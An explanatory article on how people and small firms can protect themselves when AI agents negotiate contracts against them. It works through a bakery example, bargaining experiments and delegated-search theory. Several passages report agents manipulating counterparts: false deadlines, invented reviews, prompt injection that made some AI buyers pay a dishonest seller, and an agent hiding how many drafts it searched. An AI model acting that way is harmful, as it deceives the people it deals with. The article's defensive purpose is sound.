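# How slow human parties can safely accept deals proposed by much faster AI agents

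## Why a machine's offer is risky to accept, and the steps of a safe procedure

People and small firms have begun to receive contract offers from AI agents, programs that search for deals, draft terms and answer counteroffers with little or no human help. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already run AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) describes modest early uses, in which procurement staff applied such tools to "non-critical" spending.

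The slow party in these deals is a person or an organisation run by people. It must accept or reject an offer and can examine only a few in the time available. The fast agent on the other side searches, reacts and drafts much faster than the slow party can read.

Suppose Rosa owns a small bakery chain and buys 100 tonnes of flour a year at €500 a tonne, €50,000 in all. A rival supplier wants her business, and its AI agent can draft a thousand contracts in the time she needs to read one. Each contract would save her between €0 and €10,000 a year compared with her current supplier, with every amount equally likely, so a contract picked at random would save her €5,000 on average. A thousand drafts is realistic, since one bot can run 2,000 negotiations at once, according to Human Progress' *Contract Negotiation Bots Could Soon Be on Both Sides of the Table*, which cites the supply-chain scholars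 Remko Van Hoek and Mary Lacity.

### Better than nothing, and fair

If Rosa signs nothing, she goes on paying €500 a tonne. That is her outside option, and she should measure every offer against it. Suppose the supplier can deliver the flour for €400 a tonne, all costs counted, and its own outside option is to sell nothing, because it has no other buyer. Then any price between €400 and €500 leaves both sides better off. Their total gain over their outside options, called the surplus, is 100 tonnes × €100 = €10,000, and the price determines how they split it. At €450 a tonne, each side gains €5,000. At €499, Rosa gains €100 and the supplier gains €9,900.

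Either price leaves Rosa better off than no deal. Whether a price is fair depends on how it divides the surplus, which requires a separate standard. The simplest is an equal split, though a side that carries more of the risk might reasonably ask for more.

A buyer who accepts any offer better than no deal can end up with very little. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) describes a simulated electricity market in which buyers run by language models accepted smaller and smaller gains, because a small gain was still better than a failed trade. The sellers' surplus rose throughout the simulation. When the same market ran on a cruder trial-and-error rule, the buyers' surplus stayed roughly constant.

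The logic is easy to follow in a game that Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, ran with human participants. Two players divide 100 points, taking turns to propose over at most three stages, and both get zero if they never agree. Each stage of delay multiplies the first proposer's payoff by 0.6 and the other player's by 0.4. Now work backwards, assuming that both care only about points:

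- At stage three the first proposer makes the last offer and can keep practically all 100.
- At stage two that prospect is worth 60 to the first proposer, so the other player must offer 60 and keeps 40.
- At stage one, those 40 points are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to the other player, so an opening offer of 16 is enough. The first proposer keeps 84.

Real people do not play quite like this, and in earlier experiments with the same game they often turned down offers that looked unfair. Fu and colleagues still found a substantial advantage for whoever proposed first, and it was larger when people bargained with an AI agent than with each other. People were also more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI when its earnings might go to another participant. Rosa is in that situation, since the supplier's agent earns money for the supplier's owners.

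### Four advantages of the fast agent

Reaction time is the most obvious. Say Rosa has told several suppliers that she will buy at €500 until Friday. On Wednesday a good harvest report pushes the going price down to €470. The agent processes the report and accepts her offer within a second, and she has overpaid by €3,000 before she has seen the news. (In financial markets this is latency arbitrage: profit from acting on public information before a slower trader can update an offer.)

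Speed helps a seller even when there is no news to act on, if the buyer tends to accept the first offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants bought meals and contractors' services from the AI agents of competing businesses. The assistants chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. The researchers estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The study used 2025 models, and the buyers were software rather than people. But Rosa might well hire such an assistant, and she would then need to know whether it waits to compare offers.

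The agent can also search more widely. Suppose that Rosa will sign anything that beats her current supplier, and that the agent drafts *n* contracts and shows her only the one that saves her least. Her expected saving is then €10,000 / (*n* + 1), which is €5,000 with one draft, €1,000 with nine, and just under €10 with a thousand. The agent has not lied, and the contract is still cheaper than her current supplier. If the agent instead showed her the contract that saves her most out of a thousand drafts, her expected saving would be about €9,990, so she could gain a lot from the agent's search if she could get it to work in her favour.

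Revealing information can also lead to a worse offer. If Rosa mentions in a chat that she pays €500 now, an agent that would have opened at €450 can open at €499, and the remark has cost her €4,900. An agent may be able to estimate her limit even if she never mentions a figure. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI buyer shop for headphones on behalf of an invented consumer, then gave the transcript to another model and asked it to estimate the most that consumer would pay. When the buyer had only a description of the consumer, with no budget in it, the estimates rose almost exactly one dollar for every dollar of the maximum the researchers had in mind, though individual estimates were still off by $48 on average, over a range of $50 to $500. Deleting every personal detail from the transcripts barely helped, because the way the buyer shopped still revealed the consumer's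 limit. When the buyer instead had only a budget figure and an order to keep it secret, the estimates rose just 21 cents per dollar.

A seller may also see more of the market than a buyer does. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a test in which volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one shop in Washington, a dozen eggs had four different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79, and each shopper saw only one of them while the seller could see all four.

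When five current language models bargained with each other in the *Used Car Salesbots?* experiment (2026), the side with less information took the larger share of the surplus, whichever side that was. This result contradicts standard bargaining theory, and Rosa would be unwise to count on it. People have a different weakness when they bargain with machines. Fu and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Jin in which consumers moved their counteroffers less when they faced an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed.

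The last advantage is commitment, which means binding your own future behaviour in a way the other side can observe and believe. Suppose the supplier publishes its agent's code, which shows that the agent will never sell below €490 and will end negotiations for good after one refusal. If Rosa believes it, her only choices are €490 and €500, so she accepts €490, which gives her €1,000 and the supplier €9,000. She cannot easily make the same kind of commitment. If she announces that she will pay €410 or nothing, the supplier has good reason to expect her to change her mind by Monday.

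In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni argues that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, including conditional ones. In one of his examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. His model has an AI on both sides and assumes that every commitment is fully credible, so it applies to Rosa only by analogy. If a supplier can quietly rewrite its agent's instructions tomorrow, it has not committed to anything, so Rosa should ask what prevents it from doing that. Commitment can also backfire, because if both parties lock in incompatible demands, there is no deal and each is left with its outside option.

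Early evidence suggests that these advantages cost less in practice than the worst case in the flour example. In the simulations of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker AI agents paid roughly 2% more. There is less evidence on people bargaining with an AI. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with language-model suppliers over wholesale price and quantity. In most conditions, the bargaining resembled that between humans. But the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, not talk freely. A bakery filling in a supplier's web form is in a similar position.

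### What "safe" means

A deal is safe for the slow party if that party expects to gain from it, can survive the worst possible loss, was not pushed into consenting by the other side's manipulation or false urgency, and can correct errors after signing.

The average candidate contract saves Rosa €5,000, but the agent chose which one to send her. When she applies the test of expected gain, her estimate has to allow for how it chose.

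A deal can pass that test and still have a ruinous worst case. Suppose a contract saves her €5,000 in a normal year but makes her liable for product recalls, with a one-in-fifty chance of a claim that leaves her €100,000 worse off. Her expected gain is 0.98 × €5,000 − 0.02 × €100,000 = €2,900, but if a €100,000 loss would close the bakery, she should not sign.

Consent can go wrong even when the terms are good. The agent offers Rosa a contract that saves her €4,000 and tells her that another bakery will take it in ten minutes, but the other bakery is made up. She gains, her losses are capped and she can cancel, yet her consent is flawed because the false deadline stopped her from looking for something better. The same trick would have worked with a worse contract. Bansal and colleagues tried similar tactics on AI buyers, including fake restaurant awards, invented reviews and warnings of food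 poisoning at competitors. They also tried prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the AI reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and some smaller models often sent every payment to the dishonest seller after prompt injection.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) gives a good example of errors that nobody can correct, in a simulated car-rental market. The daily rate is about $70. A twenty-clause agreement adds a refuelling charge of up to $15 and a pre-ticked extra of up to $12, which the renter can cancel online before a deadline buried in the text. A renter who pays every fee spends at most about $97, which is still less than the $120 that taxis would cost. The simulated renters, which were language models, opened the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the extra in time on only 36% of rentals. An AI assistant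 with authority to cancel raised that rate to 97%, but it fell to 13% at most when a seller required cancellation by phone.

A deal can also fail only the test of gain, as when flour costs €505 a tonne but the contract is cancellable at any time and sold without any pressure. The four tests do not include fairness, so an honest, cancellable contract at €499 passes all of them and gives Rosa 1% of the surplus. To get a better share, she needs a stricter rule about what to accept.

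### What refusing costs

Rosa could protect herself completely by refusing every offer, but she would stay at €50,000 a year and give up the €5,000 that even a blindly chosen contract would save her on average.

Trading through agents seems to produce real gains. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment at the AI company's office, agents acting for 69 employees made 186 deals over real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total. That total is the value of what was traded, and how much better off the deals left people is unknown, but 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. People represented by the weaker of two models got worse deals and did not notice, so a person's satisfaction with a deal is weak evidence that the deal was good.

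Waiting until everything is clear can also forfeit the surplus. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some society-wide agreements benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Similarly, Rosa and the supplier may both want the certainty of a fixed flour price before the harvest, but afterwards one of them will not.

So refusing everything earns her nothing, and signing anything that beats her current supplier may earn her €10. A protective procedure has to do better than both. Nobody has tested one from end to end; some of its parts rest on proofs, some on field data and some only on analogy. The steps are:

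1. Estimate how much the other side's stronger negotiator is likely to gain.
2. Fix an acceptance rule, a test that settles which offers will do, before any offer arrives.
3. If an agent will help, appoint one under a mandate, a signed statement of what it may agree to, with limits.
4. Remove the reward for speed with batches, delays and deadlines.
5. Check the contract, including terms that took a machine to find.
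6. Use a trusted third party where the two sides cannot rely on each other.
7. Keep a way to undo the deal, through withdrawal rights, staged performance or the courts.
8. Set a policy for repeated dealings with the same counterpart.
9. Find out whether the AI bargains for someone else or for itself, and adjust the earlier steps if it bargains for itself.

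## Estimating how much a stronger negotiator gains

Before Rosa answers the supplier's agent, she needs a rough idea of how much it is likely to gain at her expense. In repeated experiments between AI negotiators, the better one usually gained, though by less than the worst case in the flour example. Very few studies have included a human negotiator, and the main experiments did not isolate the effect of speed, so Rosa will have to adjust the published figures before using them.

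### The same goods, sold by different agents

Project Deal, an office market in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, is the most useful experiment here because the same items went on sale several times with different agents. Anthropic had its Claude model interview each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes, turned their answers into instructions for an agent, and let the agents trade without further contact with their owners. It ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, and nobody knew which one until the end.

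The agents closed 782 deals across the four runs, and 161 items sold at least twice. Comparing prices for the same item, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so the gain was about 13% of the mean price for sellers and 12% for buyers. In one case, the same person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when represented by Haiku and $65 when represented by Opus.

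Without the same-item comparison, the gap would have looked much bigger. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55, but those averages can mix different goods. Even the smaller estimates may be a little high as a measure of haggling, because the agents chose their own trading partners and part of Opus's advantage may have come from finding more eager ones.

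Rosa should convert such percentages into shares of the surplus, because the surplus in her deal is only a fifth of the price she pays now. If a weaker agent cost her 12% of her current €500 price, she would lose €60 a tonne, or €6,000 of the €10,000 surplus. The 2% that weaker buyers lost in the simulations of *The Automated but Risky Game* would cost her €10 a tonne, or a tenth of the surplus. Her loss would probably be closer to 2%, because she can look up the going rate for flour, whereas a used snowboard has no such rate. But this is a guess that no experiment has tested on a contract like hers.

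### Why satisfaction is a poor check

After the trading, the employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning balanced. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. When Anthropic asked them to rank the results, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher. If Rosa used such a preference to guess which agent was stronger, she would be right 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and with only 28 people even that small difference could be luck. A bigger survey might show that people notice something. But these employees could compare all four sets of results, and Rosa will never have that much information, since a person who sells a bike for $38 normally never learns that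 it could have sold for $65.

This matters to anyone who uses satisfaction as a check. A company might give its buyers a cheap purchasing agent, survey them after six months and find them content. Rosa might ask other bakers whether they are happy with the supplier. In both cases, people who got worse terms could give the same answers as everyone else and would have no reason to complain or switch.

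An agent's manner also affects how people rate it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a rental and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warmer instructions left better impressions on their counterparts and reached more deals. People who bargained with the agents tended to like the ones that other agents had rated highly (correlation 0.54).

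The warm agents in that tournament took less than others in the deals they reached, and the dominant ones took more, so friendliness was not a sign of a bad deal for the other side. But a supplier can use a friendly tone while demanding a high price. Michelle Vaccaro's co-author Jared Curhan told Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

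### What a better model changes

Better models make fewer blunders. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al.) found in simulations that some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals, which cost both consumers and merchants money. Stanford HAI's account of that research, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), describes the differences in skill between agents as wild.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how often AI models accept contracts that lose money for one party. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand and a seller without it bargained over a quantity and a total payment, which is similar to Rosa's contract. The weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the flagship models in none. Rosa can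 guard against this error by working out with a calculator what each contract costs her in a year and comparing it with €50,000.

Who gets the larger share of a profitable deal is harder to predict. When Liang and Xu paired a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, the stronger one took more. Swapping which model sold moved the split by roughly 17 percentage points, or €1,700 a year on Rosa's surplus. That swap changes the model on both sides, and changing only one side can matter much less. When they replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini and kept GPT-5.2 as the seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%, or €270 a year.

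When models from different companies negotiated, the more capable model did not reliably gain more. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model, although highly capable, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' flagships, while Google's Gemini took 67% when it bought from them. Swapping which company's model sold and which bought moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. So if the supplier tells Rosa that its agent runs on a top model, she learns little about what share she will get.

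Patience had the biggest influence on the split. Liang and Xu told each agent how much delay would hurt both sides, and those settings explained 90% of the variation in shares that their design produced. A buyer who obviously cannot wait gets less, so if Rosa's current contract runs out in September, she would do well to start negotiating in the spring. A firm can also instruct its agent to bargain as if delay hurt the firm less than it does, so the supplier's agent may seem more patient than the supplier is.

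Telling an agent to be tough seems to achieve less than people expect. In Project Deal, such instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book and had an agent swap it. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times*, agents told to be hard and unsparing did slightly better. Some cooperative agents knowingly took books that their owners ranked lower, so that everyone would go home with a book.

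Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their owners, and little of it to bad trading. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Rosa would lose in the same way if she told an agent about the price of flour but forgot to mention that she can store only two tonnes.

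More detailed instructions can still affect how well an agent negotiates. All of the agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences in their results came from the instructions entrants wrote. The full study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covered more than 180,000 negotiations. Walsh reports that the overall winner made its agent work through goals, trade-offs, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before each offer. One of the agents that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection to try to make its counterparts reveal private information.

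### Agents that bargain badly

Some models give up a strong position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, with the same model playing buyer and seller, and compared the results with records of people in the same situation. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could go down to $225,000. The median price between people was $230,000, halfway between those limits. For two of the models it was $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. When selling, several of the models revealed their lowest price early, against instructions.

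The researchers then made one side stronger or weaker by changing its alternatives and its time pressure. When GPT-4.1-nano had background information about the house, it settled at a median of $235,000 whether the buyer was strong or weak, although a strong buyer should pay less.

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but their evidence is thin because they tested only four models, all small and from 2024 and 2025. Liang and Xu also tested flagship models, which captured 98.9% of the available surplus before accounting for delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest tier. Rosa can reasonably expect a careless opponent if the supplier has bought the cheapest agent on the market, but she should not count on having one.

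People have beaten agents. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its other stock. This is a real weakness, but a flour supplier can fix it by setting a minimum price in ordinary software that the agent cannot override.

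### People against agents

The best direct evidence on people bargaining with a recent model comes from the Osaka experiment by Fu and colleagues, which used the three-stage game over 100 points described above. Of the 78 participants, mostly students, 26 bargained with each other and 52 with GPT-5.4, for ten rounds each.

When the model moved first, it offered 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds, although 16 would have been enough in theory. Forty is the most that the second player could earn by refusing, because delay multiplies that player's points by 0.4. In the group where the AI's earnings went to nobody, people refused its opening offer 18 times, and each time they earned fewer points than if they had accepted.

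In the same group, people who moved second averaged 36.7 points against the AI, slightly less than the 38.0 that people in that role averaged against another person. But people who moved first averaged 56.3 against the AI and 51.4 against a person. Each role came up equally often, so overall people did a little better against the AI, averaging 46.5 points a round instead of 44.7.

Part of the reason is that GPT-5.4 made poor counteroffers. After refusing a person's opening offer, it proposed giving that person 58 of the 100 points on average. In all 20 such cases in that group, its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it had just refused, after accounting for the loss from delay.

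This is mildly good news for Rosa, but it applies to a game in which an offer is a single number that anyone can read in a second. Her position is closer to that of the human retailers in Chen and Huang's study, from whom AI suppliers sometimes got higher prices. Liang and Xu add that those AI suppliers needed explicit guidance about the minimum profit to accept before they behaved stably.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, with people and AI players bargaining in separate games. First, 216 people traded coloured chips for real money in groups of three, and then AI players replayed the same games. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, they can both gain by trading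 it for green chips.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People proposed trades that looked fair, but the other players often refused them. GPT-4o proposed modest trades that gave a lot to the other players, who were copies of itself and usually accepted. If it made similar offers to a person, it would probably concede too much. But each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment cannot show who would win if people and models played together. The language models also date from May 2024.

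A statistical program written for this one game did better than both the people and the language models, reaching between 74% and 80% of the maximum. It listed all the values that the other players might have, struck out those that did not fit what they accepted or refused, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

A supplier could use the same method on Rosa. Suppose its program lists €440, €460, €480 and €500 a tonne as the possible maximum prices she would pay. If she refuses €470, the program strikes out €480 and €500, because the method assumes that people accept any deal that leaves them better off. But if Rosa could pay €500 and refuses €470 because she wants a fairer price, the program wrongly rules out €500 and lowers its next offer.

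### Model quality is not speed

Most of these experiments compare a better negotiator with a worse one, or one kind of player with another. Rosa also faces an opponent much faster than she is.

| Experiment | Who bargained with whom | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Project Deal (Anthropic) | Agents with agents | Model |
| Project Swap (Anthropic) | Agents with agents | Model and instructions |
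| *The Automated but Risky Game* | Agents with agents | Model |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Agents with agents; 259 people also faced agents | Instructions |
| Liang and Xu | Agents with agents | Model, maker, role and patience |
| Shah and colleagues | Agents with agents, compared with records of people | Model and strength of position |
| Qian and colleagues | People with people, agents with agents | Kind of player |
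| Fu and colleagues | People with GPT-5.4, people with people | Kind of opponent |

Replying quickly gave little or no advantage in several of these studies. The software that ran Project Deal called on agents in random order, so a faster model could not get its offer in first. The players in Osaka and the chip game took turns. Evidence on the effect of speed comes from elsewhere, mainly agent marketplaces where the first reply tends to win and price gaps between fast and slow online retailers.

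Speed can still make a good negotiator more dangerous. The flagship models in Liang and Xu's study took more rounds to agree than the weakest ones, averaging 3.25 against 2.75, and wasted less of the surplus, not counting what was lost to delay. An extra round takes a machine a few seconds, but if Rosa needs an evening to read each offer, she may well settle early to save time.

Nobody in the experiments could draft a thousand contracts and send the one worst for the buyer, either. Rosa should therefore treat the results as measuring the loss from having a weaker negotiator, and estimate the loss from being slow separately.

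### Measuring your own exposure

Rosa can copy the method Anthropic used for the folding bike. She keeps the deal and the opponent the same, changes only who represents her, and compares the prices.

1. She writes one brief, with the quantity, the delivery terms, her storage limits and her outside option of €500 a tonne.
2. She sets up a practice seller, which is an AI model with instructions to get the best price it can and a cost of €400 a tonne. Practising on the supplier's real agent would teach it her limit.
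3. A weaker model and a stronger one each negotiate for her 20 times, starting afresh every time. Then she bargains with the practice seller herself, five times.
4. She converts every result into a full price per tonne, with fees and delivery included. A negotiation that fails goes in at €500, because that is what she would then pay.
5. She compares the average prices and ignores how the conversations felt.

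Suppose the stronger model reaches 18 deals at an average of €450 and fails twice. Counting each failure as €500, its average is (18 × €450 + 2 × €500) / 20 = €455. The weaker model always reaches a deal, at an average of €473. The gap is €18 a tonne, so the weaker model would cost Rosa €1,800 a year, or 18% of the surplus. If she had left out the two failures, she would have overestimated the gap at €23.

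With 20 runs for each model, chance can shift the measured gap considerably. If single results typically differ from their average by about €20 (a standard deviation of €20), the standard error of the gap is €20 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about €6.30. Two standard errors on either side give a range of roughly €5 to €31 a tonne. With 80 runs for each model, the range would narrow to about €12 to €24, and extra runs cost very little when software does the bargaining.

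Rosa learns less from her own five sessions. If she averages €480, she does €25 a tonne worse than the stronger model, but with the same spread in results, the plausible range for that gap is €5 to €45. She can be fairly confident that the model bargains better than she does, but she doesn't know by how much. She could ask her staff to play a few sessions too.

To measure the effect of speed, she keeps the stronger model as her representative and changes only the seller. Before each offer, the practice seller drafts a hundred contracts and sends the one it ranks highest. If her average price rises from €455 to €470, the seller's extra searching costs her €15 a tonne, even with the stronger model representing her.

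The main weakness of this test is that the practice seller may bargain quite differently from the supplier's real agent. Liang and Xu found swings of 7 to 18 percentage points between companies' models. Swings that large would be worth €700 to €1,800 a year to Rosa, as much as the gap she is trying to measure. She should repeat the test with practice sellers from two or three companies, try costs of €380 and €430 as well as €400, and plan for the worst result. The stronger representative is worth paying for if it costs €300 a year and still does at least €5 a tonne better in that worst case.

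## Fixing the acceptance rule before any offer arrives

Rosa can turn down any contract the supplier's agent sends, but the agent decides which contract she sees. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Real authority depends on information, because a manager who knows little about the alternatives will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and lenient rules among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority.

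Rosa cannot easily become less busy, but she can adopt a stricter rule than accepting any offer that beats her current supplier. If she announces the minimum saving she will accept before the agent starts drafting, the agent has to find a contract that meets it or go without a deal.

### How delegated search works

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) models this situation. An agent draws *n* candidates at random. Each is worth *x* to the slow party and *y* to the agent, and the agent knows both values. It shows the slow party one candidate, which she accepts or refuses without seeing the rest. She cannot pay the agent extra for a better proposal, and can influence its choice only by announcing in advance which candidates she would accept.

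In the flour example, *x* is Rosa's yearly saving, anywhere from €0 to €10,000. Suppose the agent drafts ten contracts and interests are fully opposed, so as before it shows her the one that saves her least. Without a rule, she can expect to save €909 a year.

Now she announces that she will accept only savings of €8,000 or more. Each draft has a 20% chance of passing, so there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that all ten fail and she stays with her current supplier. Otherwise the agent shows her the passing draft that saves her least, which saves her €8,690 on average. Her expected saving is therefore 0.8926 × €8,690, or about €7,757. That is 85% of the €9,091 she could expect if she read all ten drafts and chose for herself, even though the agent favors the drafts that save her least.

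For other thresholds, write the threshold as a fraction *q* of €10,000. Her expected saving is then

€10,000 × [*q* − *qⁿ* + (1 − *qⁿ⁺¹*) / (*n* + 1)].

With ten drafts the best threshold is about €7,700, which yields €7,825, so rounding up to €8,000 costs her very little.

Once the rule is in place, the conflict of interest barely reduces Rosa's expected saving. If the supplier's profit were unrelated to her saving, the agent would in effect show her a random draft that passes the rule, and she would expect to save €8,034. Fully opposed interests lower that by less than €300.

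She would not do better with a more elaborate procedure. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that any other procedure, such as several rounds of messages, has an equivalent in which she fixes a set of acceptable contracts and the agent proposes one.

### Why a threshold secures at least half

Their main theorem holds for any distribution of values and any relation between *x* and *y*. It guarantees that some threshold on *x* alone gives the slow party, on average, at least half of what she would get by choosing the best of the *n* candidates herself.

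The proof uses a gambling problem. A gambler sees *n* prizes one after another and must take or leave each one before seeing the next, while a prophet sees them all in advance and takes the largest. A prophet inequality guarantees how close the gambler can come to the prophet. Ester Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that the gambler can expect at least half of the prophet's prize by setting one threshold beforehand and taking the first prize that passes it.

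The agent shows Rosa its favourite among the drafts that pass her threshold. A gambler who used the same threshold and saw the drafts in the agent's order of preference, favourite first, would take the same one. The gambler's guarantee holds for every order, including this one, so it also applies to Rosa.

To see why the figure is half, let the threshold θ be the median value of the best of the *n* candidates, so that this candidate has an even chance of passing.

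- The best draw can never exceed θ plus the sum of the amounts by which individual candidates exceed θ. That sum is an upper limit on the prophet's prize.
- Half the time at least one candidate passes, and the gambler gets at least θ. This contributes θ/2 to the average.
- Take any one candidate. With a probability of at least one half, all the others fall short, and if this one passes, the gambler takes it and collects its excess over θ. So the gambler receives at least half of each candidate's expected excess.

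Added together, the gambler's two amounts come to at least half of the prophet's upper limit. (If many candidates are worth exactly θ, the slow party may have to choose carefully between accepting "θ or more" and "more than θ".)

The best of Rosa's ten drafts has a median value of €9,330. Using that as her threshold would give her only €4,815 on average and no deal half the time. That threshold suits someone who wants a guarantee that holds for every distribution. Rosa knows more about her distribution, so she can do much better with a threshold of €8,000.

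In some cases, however, no rule can achieve more than half. Suppose the agent can always find a standard contract that saves Rosa €100, and has a 1% chance of also finding one that saves her €10,000, but it prefers the standard contract. If Rosa could search herself, she would expect to save 0.99 × €100 + 0.01 × €10,000 = €199. If her rule allows standard contracts, the agent always shows her one and she saves €100. If it allows only the rare contract, she saves €10,000 one time in a hundred, which is also €100 on average.

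If *x* and *y* are independent and vary continuously, the guarantee improves to about 63% with a threshold on *x*. If the slow party also sees the agent's gain, she can demand a higher *x* whenever *y* is high, and secure close to 74.5% when there are many candidates. Rosa should not rely on these figures, because they assume independence and a supplier's profit usually falls when the price does.

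### A stricter rule for a bigger search

The table gives Rosa's expected saving when interests are fully opposed.

| Rosa's rule | Agent drafts 10 contracts | Agent drafts 1,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | €909 | €10 |
| Accept €8,000 or more | €7,757 | €8,010 |
| Accept €9,950 or more | €488 | €9,893 |
| Rosa reads every draft herself | €9,091 | €9,990 |

With a thousand drafts, about 200 pass the €8,000 threshold, and the agent can pick one that barely passes. Rosa then gets little more than her minimum, and nearly all the benefit of the extra searching goes to the supplier. Raising the threshold to €9,950 recovers most of that benefit for her, with less than a 1% chance of no deal. But with only ten drafts, the same threshold would leave her without a deal 95% of the time.

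The rule should therefore become stricter as the agent searches more, so Rosa needs to know how much it searched. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing this matters more than knowing how good the proposal is for the agent. But an agent that has drafted a thousand contracts has a good reason to claim that it drafted ten, because Rosa would then apply a looser rule.

If she cannot tell, she should lean towards the lower threshold. At even odds between ten drafts and a thousand, a threshold of €8,000 gives her about €7,880 on average, and one of €9,950 gives her about €5,190. But the model assumes a fixed number of drafts, whereas software can keep drafting for almost nothing. An agent whose first ten drafts fall short may write more, so a strict threshold is probably less risky than the ten-draft column suggests.

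Searching for options can cost money. A new flour blend might need a test bake, for example. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that the guarantee of one half still holds when both sides know the list of options and the agent pays to find out whether each is feasible. The threshold then applies to an option's value after subtracting the cost of the test divided by the chance of success. If a blend would save €8,000, has a 50% chance of working and costs €1,000 to test, it scores €8,000 − €1,000/0.5 = €6,000. With more complicated options, an agent that bears the whole cost may search in ways that hurt the slow party badly. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of costly search, describes a variant in which the slow party can choose beforehand how to split the cost with the agent.

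### Knowing what to expect

Rosa can choose a good threshold only if she knows roughly what savings are possible. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) notes that with a single agent, no rule that ignores the distribution of savings can guarantee any fixed share of the best outcome. Any demand she makes might exclude every available contract, and if she makes no demand, she gets the worst one.

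Say she thinks it equally likely that savings run up to €10,000 or only up to €7,000. With ten drafts, a threshold of €8,000 gives her €7,757 in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of €3,879. A threshold of €6,000 gives her €6,845 or €5,021, an average of €5,933. Uncertainty about the market is therefore a reason to set a lower threshold. Quotes from other mills would narrow the range, and so would the practice seller from the previous step.

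She could also learn the distribution from one purchase to the next. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) gives learning rules for this, but also shows that a sufficiently patient agent can defeat any such rule by hiding good contracts.

### Seeing what an offer is worth

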